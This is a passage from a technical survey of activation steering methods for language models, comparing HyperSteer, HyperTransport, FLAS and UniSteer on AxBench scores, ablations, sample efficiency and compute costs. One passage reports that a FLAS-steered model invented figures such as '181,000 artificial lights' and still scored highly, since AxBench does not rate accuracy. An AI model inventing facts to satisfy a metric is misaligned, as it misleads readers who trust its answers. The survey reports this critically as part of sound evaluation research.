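Adding the text of the instruction helps mostly on held-out concepts. Cross-attention then adds 0.13 to 0.25 in every column. This is a little surprising, because a hypernetwork that starts as a copy of the base model should be able to compute similar activations from the text. The gain seems to come from direct access to the activations that the vector will change. Extra capacity doesn't explain it, since Sun and colleagues removed layers from the cross-attention version to keep the parameter count about equal.

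The versions also set the vector's length differently. A description-only vector always has length 1, so the user must still scale it by the concept's largest activation. When the instruction is part of the input, the hypernetwork learns the length as well. Learning the length can't account for most of cross-attention's lead, because the version given the instruction's text also learns it.

### How far the claims hold

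Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that HyperSteer performs "on par with" prompting. This is true of held-in concepts, where its cross-attention variant scores higher than prompting by 0.011 in the 2B model and 0.016 in the 9B model, about the size of the random error in such averages. On held-out concepts, it scores 20% lower than prompting in the 2B model and 14% lower in the 9B model. Prompting scores slightly higher on held-out concepts than on held-in ones, so the held-out concepts aren't harder in general, and the drop comes from the fact that HyperSteer wasn't trained on them.

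The abstract also states that HyperSteer outperforms the best activation steering methods, even on concepts absent from its training. The evidence for this is good in the 9B model, where HyperSteer scores 0.934 on held-out concepts. That is well above ReFT-r1's 0.630 and slightly above the 0.892 of RePS and the 0.903 of a constant vector trained to imitate a prompt. All of these methods were applied at the same layer, and the three that HyperSteer beat were trained on examples of the test concepts.

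In the 2B model, whether HyperSteer beats ReFT-r1 depends on ReFT-r1's layer. Sun and colleagues tested HyperSteer only at layer 20, where it scores 0.608. ReFT-r1 scores 0.509 at layer 20 and 0.633 at layer 10, while RePS scores 0.606 and 0.756 at those layers. A user with examples of the concept would therefore do better to train a RePS vector at layer 10. HyperSteer might also improve at layer 10, though, and the comparison between layers is inexact because AxBench uses different concepts for each.

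The comparison with fine-tuning is also mixed. In the 2B model, LoReFT, full fine-tuning and LoRA all score higher than HyperSteer does on held-out concepts. In the 9B model, HyperSteer's held-out score is higher than the scores of LoReFT and LoRA.

AxBench's search for a steering factor also raises the held-out scores, and someone who types a new description and generates one answer would skip that search. Sun and colleagues print five failures: the concept is missing from four of the answers, and one of those four also ignores the instruction.

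Yang and colleagues tested HyperSteer independently in a smaller set-up, with a four-layer hypernetwork, 500 training concepts, example answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, and one steering factor for all concepts. On 50 of the training concepts in Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer raised the concept rating by 0.79 compared with the unsteered model, while prompting raised it by 0.96. HyperSteer also lowered the instruction rating by 0.34 and the fluency rating by 0.16, while prompting lowered them by 0.11 and 0.01.

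In this test, HyperSteer performs worse than prompting even on concepts it was trained on. The smaller training set may be one reason, since HyperSteer improves with more training concepts. The shared steering factor may be another.

Yang and colleagues also found that HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of its effect when they cut the labelled examples per concept from 144 to a few. DiffMean did too, but ReFT-r1 and LoRA needed more data. DiffMean only has to estimate two averages. HyperSteer may need few examples of any one concept because examples of other concepts train the same weights.

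### Which design choices matter

Sun and colleagues also varied the design of HyperSteer for Gemma-2-2B. They trained each variant for one pass over the data and tested it on ten concepts.

| Variant | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, 20 layers, pretrained weights | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| Cross-attention, 20 layers, random starting weights | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| Cross-attention, 8 layers | 0.721 | 0.610 |
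| Cross-attention, 4 layers | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Cross-attention, 2 layers | 0.707 | 0.549 |
| Description only, language-modelling loss | 0.517 | 0.340 |
| Description only, reconstruction loss | 0.511 | 0.375 |

Ten concepts with five scored instructions each give 50 answers. If scores vary as much as in the earlier example, where half the answers score 1.5 and half score 0, the average of 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.11. Most of the differences in the table are smaller than that. Testing all variants on the same concepts makes the comparisons somewhat more precise, but the results are still only suggestive.

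Starting from the base model's pretrained weights raises the held-in score by 0.132 and the held-out score by 0.041. (The paper's text gives the gain as 0.112, which matches neither value.) The gain is larger on familiar descriptions, even though pretrained weights encode what words mean and might be expected to help most with unfamiliar ones. Sun, Huang and colleagues found no advantage from pretrained weights in HyperDAS, possibly because its descriptions name a limited set of attributes, 23 in RAVEL, so the hypernetwork may not need broad knowledge of language.

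The hypernetwork's depth has a small effect. Going from 2 layers to 20 raises the held-in score by 0.026 and the held-out score by 0.074. Both scores rise at every step, which makes the trend more credible than any single difference. Unseen concepts seem to benefit more from depth. For a fixed list of concepts, a much smaller hypernetwork might be enough, since 2 layers give 96% of the held-in score reached with 20.

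The last two rows compare training on the base model's output with reconstructing existing vectors, as Wu and colleagues had done. The reconstruction loss for a predicted vector Δ and a trained ReFT-r1 vector Δ* is

1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖²

When both vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(Δ, Δ*), so the whole loss is 3(1 − cos(Δ, Δ*)) and training only has to match the direction.

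The two losses performed about equally well. Reconstruction was slightly better on held-out concepts and slightly worse on held-in ones, but both differences are well within the random error. Sun and colleagues chose the language-modelling loss, which has practical advantages. Reconstruction requires a trained vector for every training concept, and it can't train the versions that depend on the instruction, because ReFT-r1 provides only one target per concept. Matching a direction may also be the wrong goal, since Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found that vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 could steer about equally well.

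Reconstruction is still useful where trained targets are available. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate input for steering. This input has 844 units, each representing a group of related SAE features, and a user steers the model by setting the units' weights. To turn a one-sentence description into weights, they first compared its text embedding with the embeddings of the units' descriptions. The resulting weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to weights computed from labelled examples, so choosing units by their descriptions was nearly useless.

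A small correction, trained by reconstruction, raised the similarity to 0.41 on held-out concepts, which is still an angle of about 66 degrees from the target. Similarity to the target also doesn't measure how well the weights steer.

### One concept, many vectors

With cross-attention, a concept can have many steering vectors instead of one. To see how much a concept's vectors vary, Sun and colleagues generated 250 vectors for each of ten held-out concepts, including legal terminology and references to Java interfaces.

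Vectors for the same concept were very similar. Vectors for different concepts were also somewhat similar, much more so than in the description-only version, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the prompts' shared wording and structure. They found no geometric patterns among the vectors for a single concept, and they attribute this to the similarity of their test prompts. In every layer of the hypernetwork they examined, nearly all of the description's tokens drew on the same one or few tokens of the instruction, so the hypernetwork may use little of the instruction.

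These results suggest that each vector consists of a large part that belongs to the concept and a smaller part that depends on the instruction. Steering with the average of a concept's 250 vectors would test how much the smaller part matters, but Sun and colleagues don't report such a test. If the average worked nearly as well as the individual vectors, users could compute it once and store it like any other steering vector. If it worked much worse, the adjustment for each instruction would be essential.

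Cross-attention also changes what per-vector efficacy means. A researcher can test a fixed vector on a sample of instructions and store it in a dictionary with its score. With cross-attention, the hypernetwork generates a new, untested vector for each instruction. The researcher can only measure how well the hypernetwork handles a description on average, and can't discard weak vectors in advance the way Arad and colleagues do with SAE features.

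In return, the vector can adapt to each question. This could avoid a problem Tan and colleagues found with fixed vectors, which often push the model the wrong way on some questions. HyperSteer's higher average is consistent with this, but the published averages don't show whether fewer answers go wrong or the successful ones get better. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Steering Vector* that the vector is still the same at every token within an answer.

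Successful steering with HyperSteer is also weaker evidence about how the base model represents a concept. A difference in means is computed from the base model's own activations, so if it steers well, the base model probably has a usable direction for the concept. HyperSteer's vector comes from a second language model of almost the same size, which might compute what a contract about bread should contain and encode this in the vector.

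Sun, Huang and colleagues raise the same concern about HyperDAS, which might insert new information into a model instead of finding what is already there. They limited the risk by hiding part of the text from the hypernetwork and penalising it for spreading a change over many tokens. HyperSteer has no such restrictions, which matters to a researcher who wants to study the base model but not to a user who only wants a contract.

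### Smaller hypernetworks

HyperSteer's size is a practical drawback, because the user has to run a second model about as large as the first. Hypernetworks for narrower tasks can be far smaller. *VISTA* (2026) describes one with 2.4 million parameters that steers Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward a particular person's values. It takes a numerical summary of those values, inferred from a few survey answers, instead of a description, and outputs a single unit vector, which the method adds at layer 10. As in HyperSteer, the hypernetwork is trained by passing gradients through the frozen language model, in this case to help it predict the person's answers to multiple-choice questions.

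Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, apply the idea to image generators, with concepts such as "Caravaggio" and "underwater". A frozen encoder called CLIP, which represents texts and images in a shared space, turns sentences about the concept into an embedding. An MLP with about 5 million parameters then computes two vectors w and b for each steered layer, which change the activation a to

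(1 − λ)a + λ(w ⊙ a + b)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The strength λ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the full change. Training makes the steered activations resemble those the generator produces when the prompt asks for the concept. It needs only example prompts for each concept, whereas HyperSteer needs a target answer for every instruction.

Maiorca and colleagues trained and validated HyperTransport on 618 concepts and tested it on 158 others. On one generator, it scored 0.280 for how well the images matched the concept, compared with 0.278 for the method it imitates, which trains separately on every test concept. Images without steering scored 0.204. HyperTransport preserved the content of the original prompt slightly less well, at 0.416 compared with 0.431. These results come from 32 sentences per concept. With only one, the concept score fell to 0.247.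 All the concepts are properties of a whole image, such as style, palette or setting, so the results may not apply to AxBench's more varied list.

The choice of encoder mattered mainly for unseen concepts. On training concepts, CLIP encoders scored 0.287 to 0.288 and three general-purpose text encoders scored 0.282 to 0.283. On unseen concepts, the CLIP encoders scored 0.268 to 0.271 and the text encoders scored 0.251 to 0.258. A good representation of the description may therefore matter more for unseen concepts than for training concepts. However, the scores were also computed with CLIP, which could favour hypernetworks that use it.

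## Steering with a flow conditioned on the description

HyperSteer adds the same vector to every token of an answer. In *Beyond Steering Vectors*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead train a network that moves each token's activation in several small steps and computes a new direction before each step. Their method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), also works from a written description. Its published AxBench scores are higher than prompting's, even for concepts it wasn't trained on.

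### Velocity fields and Euler integration

A velocity field assigns a direction and a speed to every point in a space, as a wind map does. A balloon released into the wind follows a path that bends wherever the wind changes direction. A flow is the rule that takes each starting point to the place reached after a given time.

Euler integration approximates such a path with straight steps. It reads the velocity v at the current point h, moves at that velocity for a short time, and repeats. For a total time T and N steps, each step is

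h ← h + (T/N) v(h)

Suppose activations have two dimensions, the first for how formal a text is and the second for how many legal terms it contains. At a point with formality f, the velocity is (1, f), so formality rises at a constant rate and legal terms accumulate faster as the text becomes more formal. The activation starts at (0, 0), and T is 3.

| Method | Step | Velocity | Position after the step |
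|---|---|---|---|
| One step of length 3 | 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Three steps of length 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| | 3 | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |

The single step produces formal text without legal terms, because the velocity at the starting point has no legal component. With three steps, legal terms appear once formality has begun to rise. More steps bring the end point closer to (3, 4.5), where the exact path ends.

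The result also depends on the starting point. If the activation starts at (2, 0), for a text that is already formal, the same three steps take it to (5, 9), a shift of (3, 9) instead of (3, 3).

If the velocity is the same vector w everywhere, the flow moves any activation h to h + Tw, regardless of the number of steps. This is ordinary steering with T in place of α. Adding a fixed vector is therefore a special case of a flow, and one Euler step computes it exactly.

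### How FLAS works

In FLAS, the velocity v(h, t, c) depends on the activation h, the time t since the start of the flow, and the description c. The steered activation is

h′ = h + ∫₀ᵀ v(h_t, t, c) dt

where h_t is the activation at time t. FLAS approximates this integral with three Euler steps at layer 20. The user sets the steering strength through T, the flow time.

Two networks compute the velocity. The first, the concept encoder, reuses the base model's embeddings, first two layers and final normalisation to turn a description such as "write as a legal contract" into one vector per token. The second, the FlowBlock, resembles one extra layer of the base model and is the only part that Jin and colleagues train. It first adds a representation of t to the activation. Cross-attention then adds information from the description, self-attention adds information from earlier tokens of the instruction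 and answer, and a feedforward network processes the result. The velocity is the FlowBlock's output minus its input.

When the user asks how to bake bread, FLAS runs the FlowBlock at each token to get a velocity, then moves the activation at that velocity for a third of the flow time. It repeats this twice, each time with the new activation and the new value of t. The base model's remaining layers then process the result. The tokens "flour" and "hereby" have different activations, so FLAS can push them in different directions.

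The training data is Concept16K without 500 concepts that Jin and colleagues set aside. As with HyperSteer, the base model's weights stay fixed, and training makes the example answers more probable. Training also draws T at random between 0.5 and 2, so that one network learns to steer at a range of strengths. The loss has two parts:

−Σ log P(y_i | x, earlier tokens of y; steered activations) + 0.1 · L_div

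L_div is a diversity penalty that grows with the cosine similarity between the last-step velocities of different concepts in the same training batch. It discourages the network from settling on a single direction for all concepts, which could happen early in training, when the language-modelling loss gives only a weak signal for telling them apart.

### Scores and ablations

The table gives overall scores at layer 20. Each FLAS score covers 100 concepts with ten instructions each, all at T = 2.

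| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

FLAS scores lower on held-out concepts than on held-in ones by 0.010 in the 2B model and 0.072 in the 9B model, compared with 0.134 and 0.157 for HyperSteer. A version of FLAS for Qwen3-4B scores 0.960 on held-out concepts, although its training and test concepts both come from Gemma's SAE features.

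Jin and colleagues also removed or changed parts of FLAS and tested each variant on the held-out concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

| Variant | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full version, three Euler steps | 1.015 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Layer 15 instead of layer 20 | 0.946 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| No cross-attention | 0.109 |

The description reaches the FlowBlock only through cross-attention. Without it, FLAS uses the same velocity field for every concept, and its score falls to about the level of AxBench's weakest methods. The high scores therefore depend on the description and don't come from a general change to the text.

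With a single step, FLAS scores 0.229 higher than HyperSteer, which is over half of the full version's lead. The one-step version gives each token its own displacement but can't move it along a curved path, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the per-token displacements. The comparison is rough, because the two teams tested different concepts.

More than three steps bring no significant gain. Going from one step to three may help because the flow can follow a curved path, or simply because each step runs the FlowBlock again, which triples the network's depth. Comparing the three-step version with a single step through three stacked FlowBlocks, which has the same depth but doesn't follow a path, would show which explanation is right.

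The diversity penalty matters most when steering is strong. At a flow time of T = 4, twice the highest value in training, the full version has an average concept rating of 1.33 and a fluency rating of about 0.85. Without the penalty, the concept rating levels off near 1.05 at about T = 1.5 and then declines, while fluency falls to about 0.2 at T = 4.

Layer 10 works about as well as layer 20. Self-attention may be unnecessary, since the developers left it out of a later release for a larger model, flas-ai's *FLAS — Qwen3-8B*, but they give no scores for that version.

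### What the paths show about linear representations

Jin and colleagues traced the paths of activations through a ten-step version of FLAS, averaging over the tokens of each answer. The paths for all concepts start in roughly the same direction, then turn sharply toward a region specific to each concept. At flow times of 2 and 3, the late steps have cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early steps.

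The direction also varies between tokens. In the three-step version, the total displacements of two tokens in the same text have an average cosine similarity of 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. Displacements are more similar for nearby tokens than for distant ones. They are also more similar when both tokens are in the instruction, or both are in the answer, than when one is in each.

Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved paths that differ from token to token, and that earlier assumptions about the geometry of activation space may be incomplete. Their results show that a trained steering method can do better when it is free to vary the direction, but not that the base model lacks a linear direction for a concept.

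The bend in the paths is weak evidence about the base model, because the later layers receive only the end point. Training uses flow times as short as 0.5, so every position on the path from that time onward must work as an end point. Positions before that never reach the later layers during training, so they could be anywhere. The diversity penalty applies only to the last step, so it pushes apart the late directions of different concepts but lets the early ones coincide. Paths that start the same way for every concept and then bend may therefore be partly a product of the training loss.

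The variation between tokens is better evidence that one fixed vector is too simple, but it is compatible with a linear representation. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, random directions typically have cosine similarities of about 0.02 in magnitude, so an average of 0.294 means that the displacements have a lot in common. If each displacement were the sum of a vector shared by all tokens and an unrelated one of its own, with the same lengths at every token, the shared vector would be about 54% as long as the displacement, because 0.54² is about 0.29. The shared vector could be the concept's direction, with the rest adapting the concept to the sentence, or it could be a direction that FLAS uses for every concept, like the initial direction of the paths. Comparing the shared vectors of different concepts would help to distinguish these explanations.

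High scores are also possible without varying the direction. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer PSR varies only the strength from token to token, yet on Gemma-2-9B it scores about the same as FLAS does on held-out concepts. On Gemma-2-2B it scores well below FLAS, even though PSR trains on examples of every test concept. Varying the direction may therefore help in the smaller model.

### The comparison with prompting

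Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned steering method to outperform prompting consistently on AxBench. PSR, which appeared in the same month, also beat prompting on both Gemma models. FLAS stands out because it scores higher than prompting on concepts for which it had no examples.

On held-out concepts, FLAS leads prompting by 0.253 in the 2B model but only 0.022 in the 9B model. Jin and colleagues copied the prompting scores from earlier papers instead of running prompting on their own test concepts. The held-out scores come from Sun and colleagues, who had set aside different concepts. The choice of 100 test concepts can change the score by more than 0.022, so the result doesn't establish that FLAS beats prompting in the 9B model. The lead in the 2B model is too large for the choice of concepts to explain.

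The answers may also have differed in length. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 256 tokens, twice AxBench's usual limit for Gemma 2, which leaves more room for the concept to appear but also for the text to go wrong. They also compare FLAS's score on Qwen3-4B with prompting's score on Gemma-2-2B, which can't show which method works better on Qwen.

Most other steering methods in AxBench benefit from a search for the best factor for each concept, so the fixed flow time counts in favour of FLAS. The evaluation instructions that flas-ai released with the code describe such a search for FLAS too, so following them could give higher scores than the published ones.

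Yang and colleagues tested FLAS in the same small set-up as HyperSteer, which allows a direct comparison with prompting. FLAS raised the concept rating by 1.06, slightly more than prompting's 0.96. But it lowered the instruction rating by 0.67, about six times as much as prompting did. It also lowered the fluency rating by 0.15, while prompting hardly changed it. As with HyperSteer, the smaller training set may have hurt FLAS. Yang and colleagues also used a flow time of 2.5, which gave the best average overall score but is outside the training range.

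The examples that Jin and colleagues print show that an answer can score higher without being more accurate. For the concept "numerical references or identifiers", one instruction asked why stars are hard to see from a city. The model steered by FLAS mentioned "181,000 artificial lights" and "$1,200 in damages", figures it appears to have made up, and scored 1.2. The prompted model gave an ordinary explanation without numbers and scored 0. For a question about Nietzsche, the FLAS-steered model invented a rating scheme with codes such as "A10B5" and also scored 1.2. AxBench doesn't rate accuracy, so these inventions didn't lower the scores.

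### UniSteer

FLAS learns its velocity field from the text that the base model should write. Flow matching instead learns a field from recorded activations. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) applied it to a single property, moving activations typical of wordy reasoning to where those of concise reasoning lie. A fixed vector can align the averages of the two groups but, unlike a flow, can't correct a difference in their spread or shape. The researchers had to handle a few extremely large activation values, which disrupted training and could send the steered activations toward infinity.

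Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, extend flow matching to arbitrary descriptions. Their network learns which activations are typical of text that fits a description c. For each training example, they take a recorded activation a₁ and a random noise vector a₀ of the same length, and mix the two:

a_t = (1 − t) a₀ + t a₁

The straight line from the noise to the activation has the constant velocity a₁ − a₀. Training minimises the squared error of the network's prediction:

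‖v(a_t, t, c) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

The network also receives the layer and the token's position. If the noise is (−1, 1) and the activation is (3, 0), the halfway point is (1, 0.5), and the velocity along this training line is (4, −1). Other training lines pass near (1, 0.5) with different velocities, and the network learns their average. Following the averaged field from random noise leads to an activation typical of the description. These paths can bend even though every training line is straight, which is another reason not to infer much about a language model's geometry from a curved flow.

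UniSteer starts from the activation that the base model has just computed. It follows the flow backward, partway toward noise, conditioned on a description of the current behaviour, and then forward again conditioned on the description of the desired concept. Going further back removes more of the original activation and allows a larger change. UniSteer injects the result into the base model's middle layer.

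Time therefore means different things in the two methods. In FLAS, it measures how far steering has gone, and three Euler steps are enough. In UniSteer, it runs from pure noise at 0 to a real activation at 1, and on AxBench the method takes 30 steps back toward noise before moving forward.

The training objectives also differ. FLAS backpropagates through the base model, so training rewards displacements that produce the desired text. UniSteer's loss rewards only a good match to recorded activations and does not depend on what the base model writes after an edit.

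UniSteer strengthens its edits with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training, the network sometimes receives an empty description, so it learns a general velocity v_∅ as well as one for each description. The usual formula for steering is then

v = v_∅ + w (v_c − v_∅)

With w = 1, this is the velocity for the description. For AxBench, Shi and colleagues searched values of w from 50 to 70. With w this large, the activation may be far from those the network was trained to produce, which weakens the idea that UniSteer steers by producing typical activations.

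Shi and colleagues trained one network for each of three base models, on about 270,000 examples from several datasets. The table compares UniSteer with the best of the other methods they tested, counting no steering as a method. The persona test covers three traits, including sycophancy. TruthfulQA measures whether answers are both truthful and informative. RECAST-10 uses requests with up to ten automatically checkable constraints and measures how often an answer satisfies all of them.

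| Test | Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, ten concepts (0 to 2) | UniSteer | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| | Best other | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Persona traits (0 to 100) | UniSteer | 72.0 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| | Best other | 67.3 | 54.7 | 80.7 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | UniSteer | 68.0 | 71.4 | 90.8 |
| | Best other | 72.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| RECAST-10 (%) | UniSteer | 6.8 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
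| | Best other | 5.8 | 5.2 | 11.5 |

A single network thus matches or beats methods fitted separately to each behaviour in most of these tests. LoReFT was the best other method on AxBench in all three models, while difference-in-means vectors scored between 0.04 and 0.14. The lead of 0.08 over LoReFT in the largest model could easily be chance, because the test used ten concepts and ten instructions per concept. The persona scores exclude answers with a coherence score of 40 or less, so these incoherent answers do not lower a method's score.

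UniSteer takes several constraints in one description, which avoids adding separate vectors that might interfere with each other. The gains were small, and with up to five constraints it did no better than the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B, at 21.5% for both. When the constraint was that an answer begin in a particular way, Shi and colleagues found that the edits pointed more toward the constraint's difference-in-means vector at the first tokens than at later ones. Like FLAS, UniSteer adapts its intervention to the token, and here the adaptation partly follows a linear direction.

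Because UniSteer models the activations themselves, it can also classify text. It takes an activation partway to noise and back under each candidate label, then picks the label whose result is closest to the original activation. On ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, its accuracy was 80%, 82% and 85% for the three models, compared with 80%, 77% and 77% for LoReFT.

These experiments provide little evidence about unseen concepts. The training data includes examples from AxBench's Concept500 and from the persona dataset, and Shi and colleagues designed it to cover every family of attributes in their tests. They also didn't compare UniSteer with prompting. Yang and colleagues catalogue UniSteer but don't test it. Its AxBench scores aren't comparable with those of FLAS because the base models and concepts differ.

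## What each additional concept costs

Sun and colleagues justify HyperSteer partly by the resources each new supervised vector needs. The comparison has four parts: any shared training needed before a method can steer toward anything, any example texts needed for each new concept, any training needed for each new concept, and any slowdown when the intervention runs.

The table gives these figures for Gemma-2-2B. A TFLOP here means a trillion arithmetic operations, not a trillion per second.

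| Method | Shared training | Examples per new concept | Training per new concept | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.8 to 15 million TFLOPs per dictionary (estimate) | None | None, if a feature exists | Almost unchanged |
| DiffMean | None | 72, plus 72 shared ones | About 35 TFLOPs (estimate) | Almost unchanged |
| ReFT-r1 | None | 72, plus 72 shared ones | 666 TFLOPs | Almost unchanged |
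| HyperSteer | 1.4 to 4.5 million TFLOPs (partly an estimate) | None | None | Prompt processing takes 3.5 times as long |
| FLAS | Up to 80,000 steps of 32 examples | None | None | Each token takes 1.5 times as long |
| Prompting | None | None | One call to GPT-4o-mini | A longer prompt |

### What an SAE costs before the first concept

Gemma Scope used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, according to Lieberum and colleagues. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the figure at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 63 billion TFLOPs. It produced more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, or about 2,100 TFLOPs per feature. This is three times the compute for a ReFT-r1 vector, but the total covers several versions of each SAE with different levels of sparsity, and steering requires only one version.

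A fairer comparison uses one SAE at one layer. The SAE with 16,000 features for a layer of Gemma-2-2B has about 75 million weights, and DeepMind trained it on activations from 4 billion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, this training takes 1.8 million TFLOPs, or 110 per feature. Running the language model on those tokens to produce the activations takes roughly another 13 million TFLOPs for layer 20. DeepMind stored and reused the activations, so only part of that compute counts toward each SAE.

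Wu and colleagues write that supervised dictionaries take less compute than SAEs. This is clearly true of DiffMean. For ReFT-r1, it depends on whether the SAE's total includes the compute for generating its training activations. Training 16,000 ReFT-r1 vectors takes 10.7 million TFLOPs, which is less than building an SAE from scratch but about six times as much as training one on activations that already exist.

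Storage is expensive too. The activations for one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes. DeepMind calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. These costs recur with each new family of base models. For the Gemma 3 suite, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters.

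### Data, training and tuning for one vector

When Wu and colleagues built AxBench, GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million tokens written. They report a cost of less than $0.00006 per example, enough for at most 100 written tokens, so the examples are short. Each concept has 144 examples, which they report cost about $0.008 in total. At that price, data for 16,000 concepts would cost about $128. The true figure is probably lower, because the model to be steered writes the 72 negative examples, which all concepts share.

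Training also takes little compute for a model of this size. An A100, a common data-centre graphics processor, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At a third of that speed, training one ReFT-r1 vector takes about six seconds, and 16,000 vectors take a little over a day. A DiffMean vector takes about a twentieth as much compute.

The search for a steering factor can cost more than the examples. To choose among 14 factors on five instructions, AxBench needs 70 answers and three ratings for each, or 210 calls to the judge. At 400 input tokens and 80 output tokens per call, the search costs about $0.023 per concept, or about $360 for 16,000 concepts. This is in addition to the $0.008 per concept for the examples. Generating the 70 answers one at a time would take about five minutes, though batching is much faster. FLAS avoids the search by using one flow time for every concept.

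Prompting also has a small set-up cost, as Jin and colleagues point out, because GPT-4o-mini writes a separate steering prompt for each concept. At about 150 tokens per prompt, 16,000 concepts cost less than $2. A user can avoid the call to GPT-4o-mini by putting the concept description into a fixed sentence. When Yang and colleagues tested 50 text concepts, the fixed sentence raised Gemma-2-9B's overall score by 0.98, compared with 1.03 for specially written prompts. The difference was larger in the 2B model, where the gains were 0.60 and 0.84.

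### When HyperSteer's training pays off

Sun and colleagues measured how HyperSteer's training cost depends on the number of concepts. They trained it on sets of between 10 and 16,000 concepts, each of which included the same ten test concepts. They stopped each run when the loss on new instructions for those ten matched the loss of separately trained ReFT-r1 vectors. Dividing the compute by the number of concepts c gave a cost per concept, to which they fitted the curve

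f(c) = 87.7 + 1521 · e^(−0.0034c) TFLOPs

A ReFT-r1 vector costs about 666 TFLOPs however many others there are. Sun and colleagues don't calculate a break-even point, but it follows from their figures:

87.7 + 1521 · e^(−0.0034c) = 666

e^(−0.0034c) = 0.380

c ≈ 284

The reported uncertainty in the ReFT-r1 figure, about 21 TFLOPs either way, puts this between roughly 275 and 295 concepts. The totals are the compute per concept multiplied by c.

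| Concepts | ReFT-r1, total TFLOPs | HyperSteer, total TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,700 | 15,600 |
| 284 | 189,000 | 189,000 |
| 1,000 | 666,000 | 138,000 |
| 16,000 | 10.7 million | 1.4 million |

According to the curve, training on 1,000 concepts takes less total compute than training on 284. This could be true if examples of other concepts help HyperSteer learn the ten test concepts, so that it reaches the target in fewer steps. It could also be an artefact of the fitted formula.

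These totals are for matching ReFT-r1 on ten concepts in the training set. The paper's conclusion calls the loss held-out, but the appendix describes the concepts as held-in, so the curve doesn't show how much training it takes to steer well toward unseen concepts. HyperSteer's published scores came from three passes over about 1.15 million answers, and the curve leaves out most of that training.

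Sun and colleagues don't report the compute for that full run, but a rough estimate is possible. Running the base model on a 150-token example takes about 0.8 TFLOPs, and the backward pass and the hypernetwork add perhaps 0.5, for a total of about 4.5 million TFLOPs over some 3.5 million examples. By this estimate, HyperSteer's compute advantage at 16,000 concepts shrinks from a factor of 7.6 to about 2.4, although the extra training also raises its held-in score well above ReFT-r1's.

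Jin and colleagues don't give a compute figure for FLAS. They capped training at 80,000 steps of 32 examples each, or about 2.6 million examples, which is somewhat fewer than HyperSteer processed. They stopped training early, when the validation loss was lowest.

Both generators need positive examples for about 16,000 concepts before they can handle a new one, and writing those examples would cost about $70 at AxBench's price. For someone who needs 20 concepts and has no generator, training 20 vectors is far cheaper. Someone who downloads a trained generator doesn't pay for its training, provided it fits their base model.

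### How few examples are enough

Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on 6 to 144 examples for each of ten concepts, using three random seeds. Steering at the earlier layers improved with more data and then levelled off. They concluded that the cost per concept could fall further.

Yang and colleagues found a larger loss. The table shows how much each method raised the overall score above the unsteered model's, with 24 and 144 examples per concept. Each number covers 50 concepts. The test prompts and sampling settings differed between the 24-example and 144-example results, so the comparison between them is only approximate.

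| Method | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR at all layers | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| DiffMean | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In the 9B model, HyperSteer and PSR keep nearly 80% of their gain with a sixth of the data, while ReFT-r1 keeps 40% and FLAS keeps 20%. All five methods lose more of their gain in the 2B model. HyperSteer and FLAS were trained on the same 500 concepts here, so the number of concepts can't explain the difference between them.

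Part of the loss may come from the steering factor. Yang and colleagues chose it using the full data and kept it for the smaller sets, but a vector trained on 24 examples may need a different strength. The choice of examples also matters when there are few of them. For ReFT-r1 in the 2B model, the gain for a given concept had a standard deviation of 0.06 across five sets of 24 examples, which is large compared with the average gain of 0.10.

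Cutting the data from 144 examples per concept to 24 would save about $107 over 16,000 concepts, which is little reason to accept weaker vectors. Sample efficiency matters more when people have to write the examples or when only a few exist.

### Running time and memory

Jin and colleagues timed several methods on one A100, running one request at a time and generating 128 tokens for each. The prompt column gives the time to process the prompt, and the token column gives the time per generated token, both in milliseconds. The last column gives the number of parameters each method adds to the 2B and 9B models.

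| Method | 2B, prompt | 2B, token | 9B, prompt | 9B, token | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
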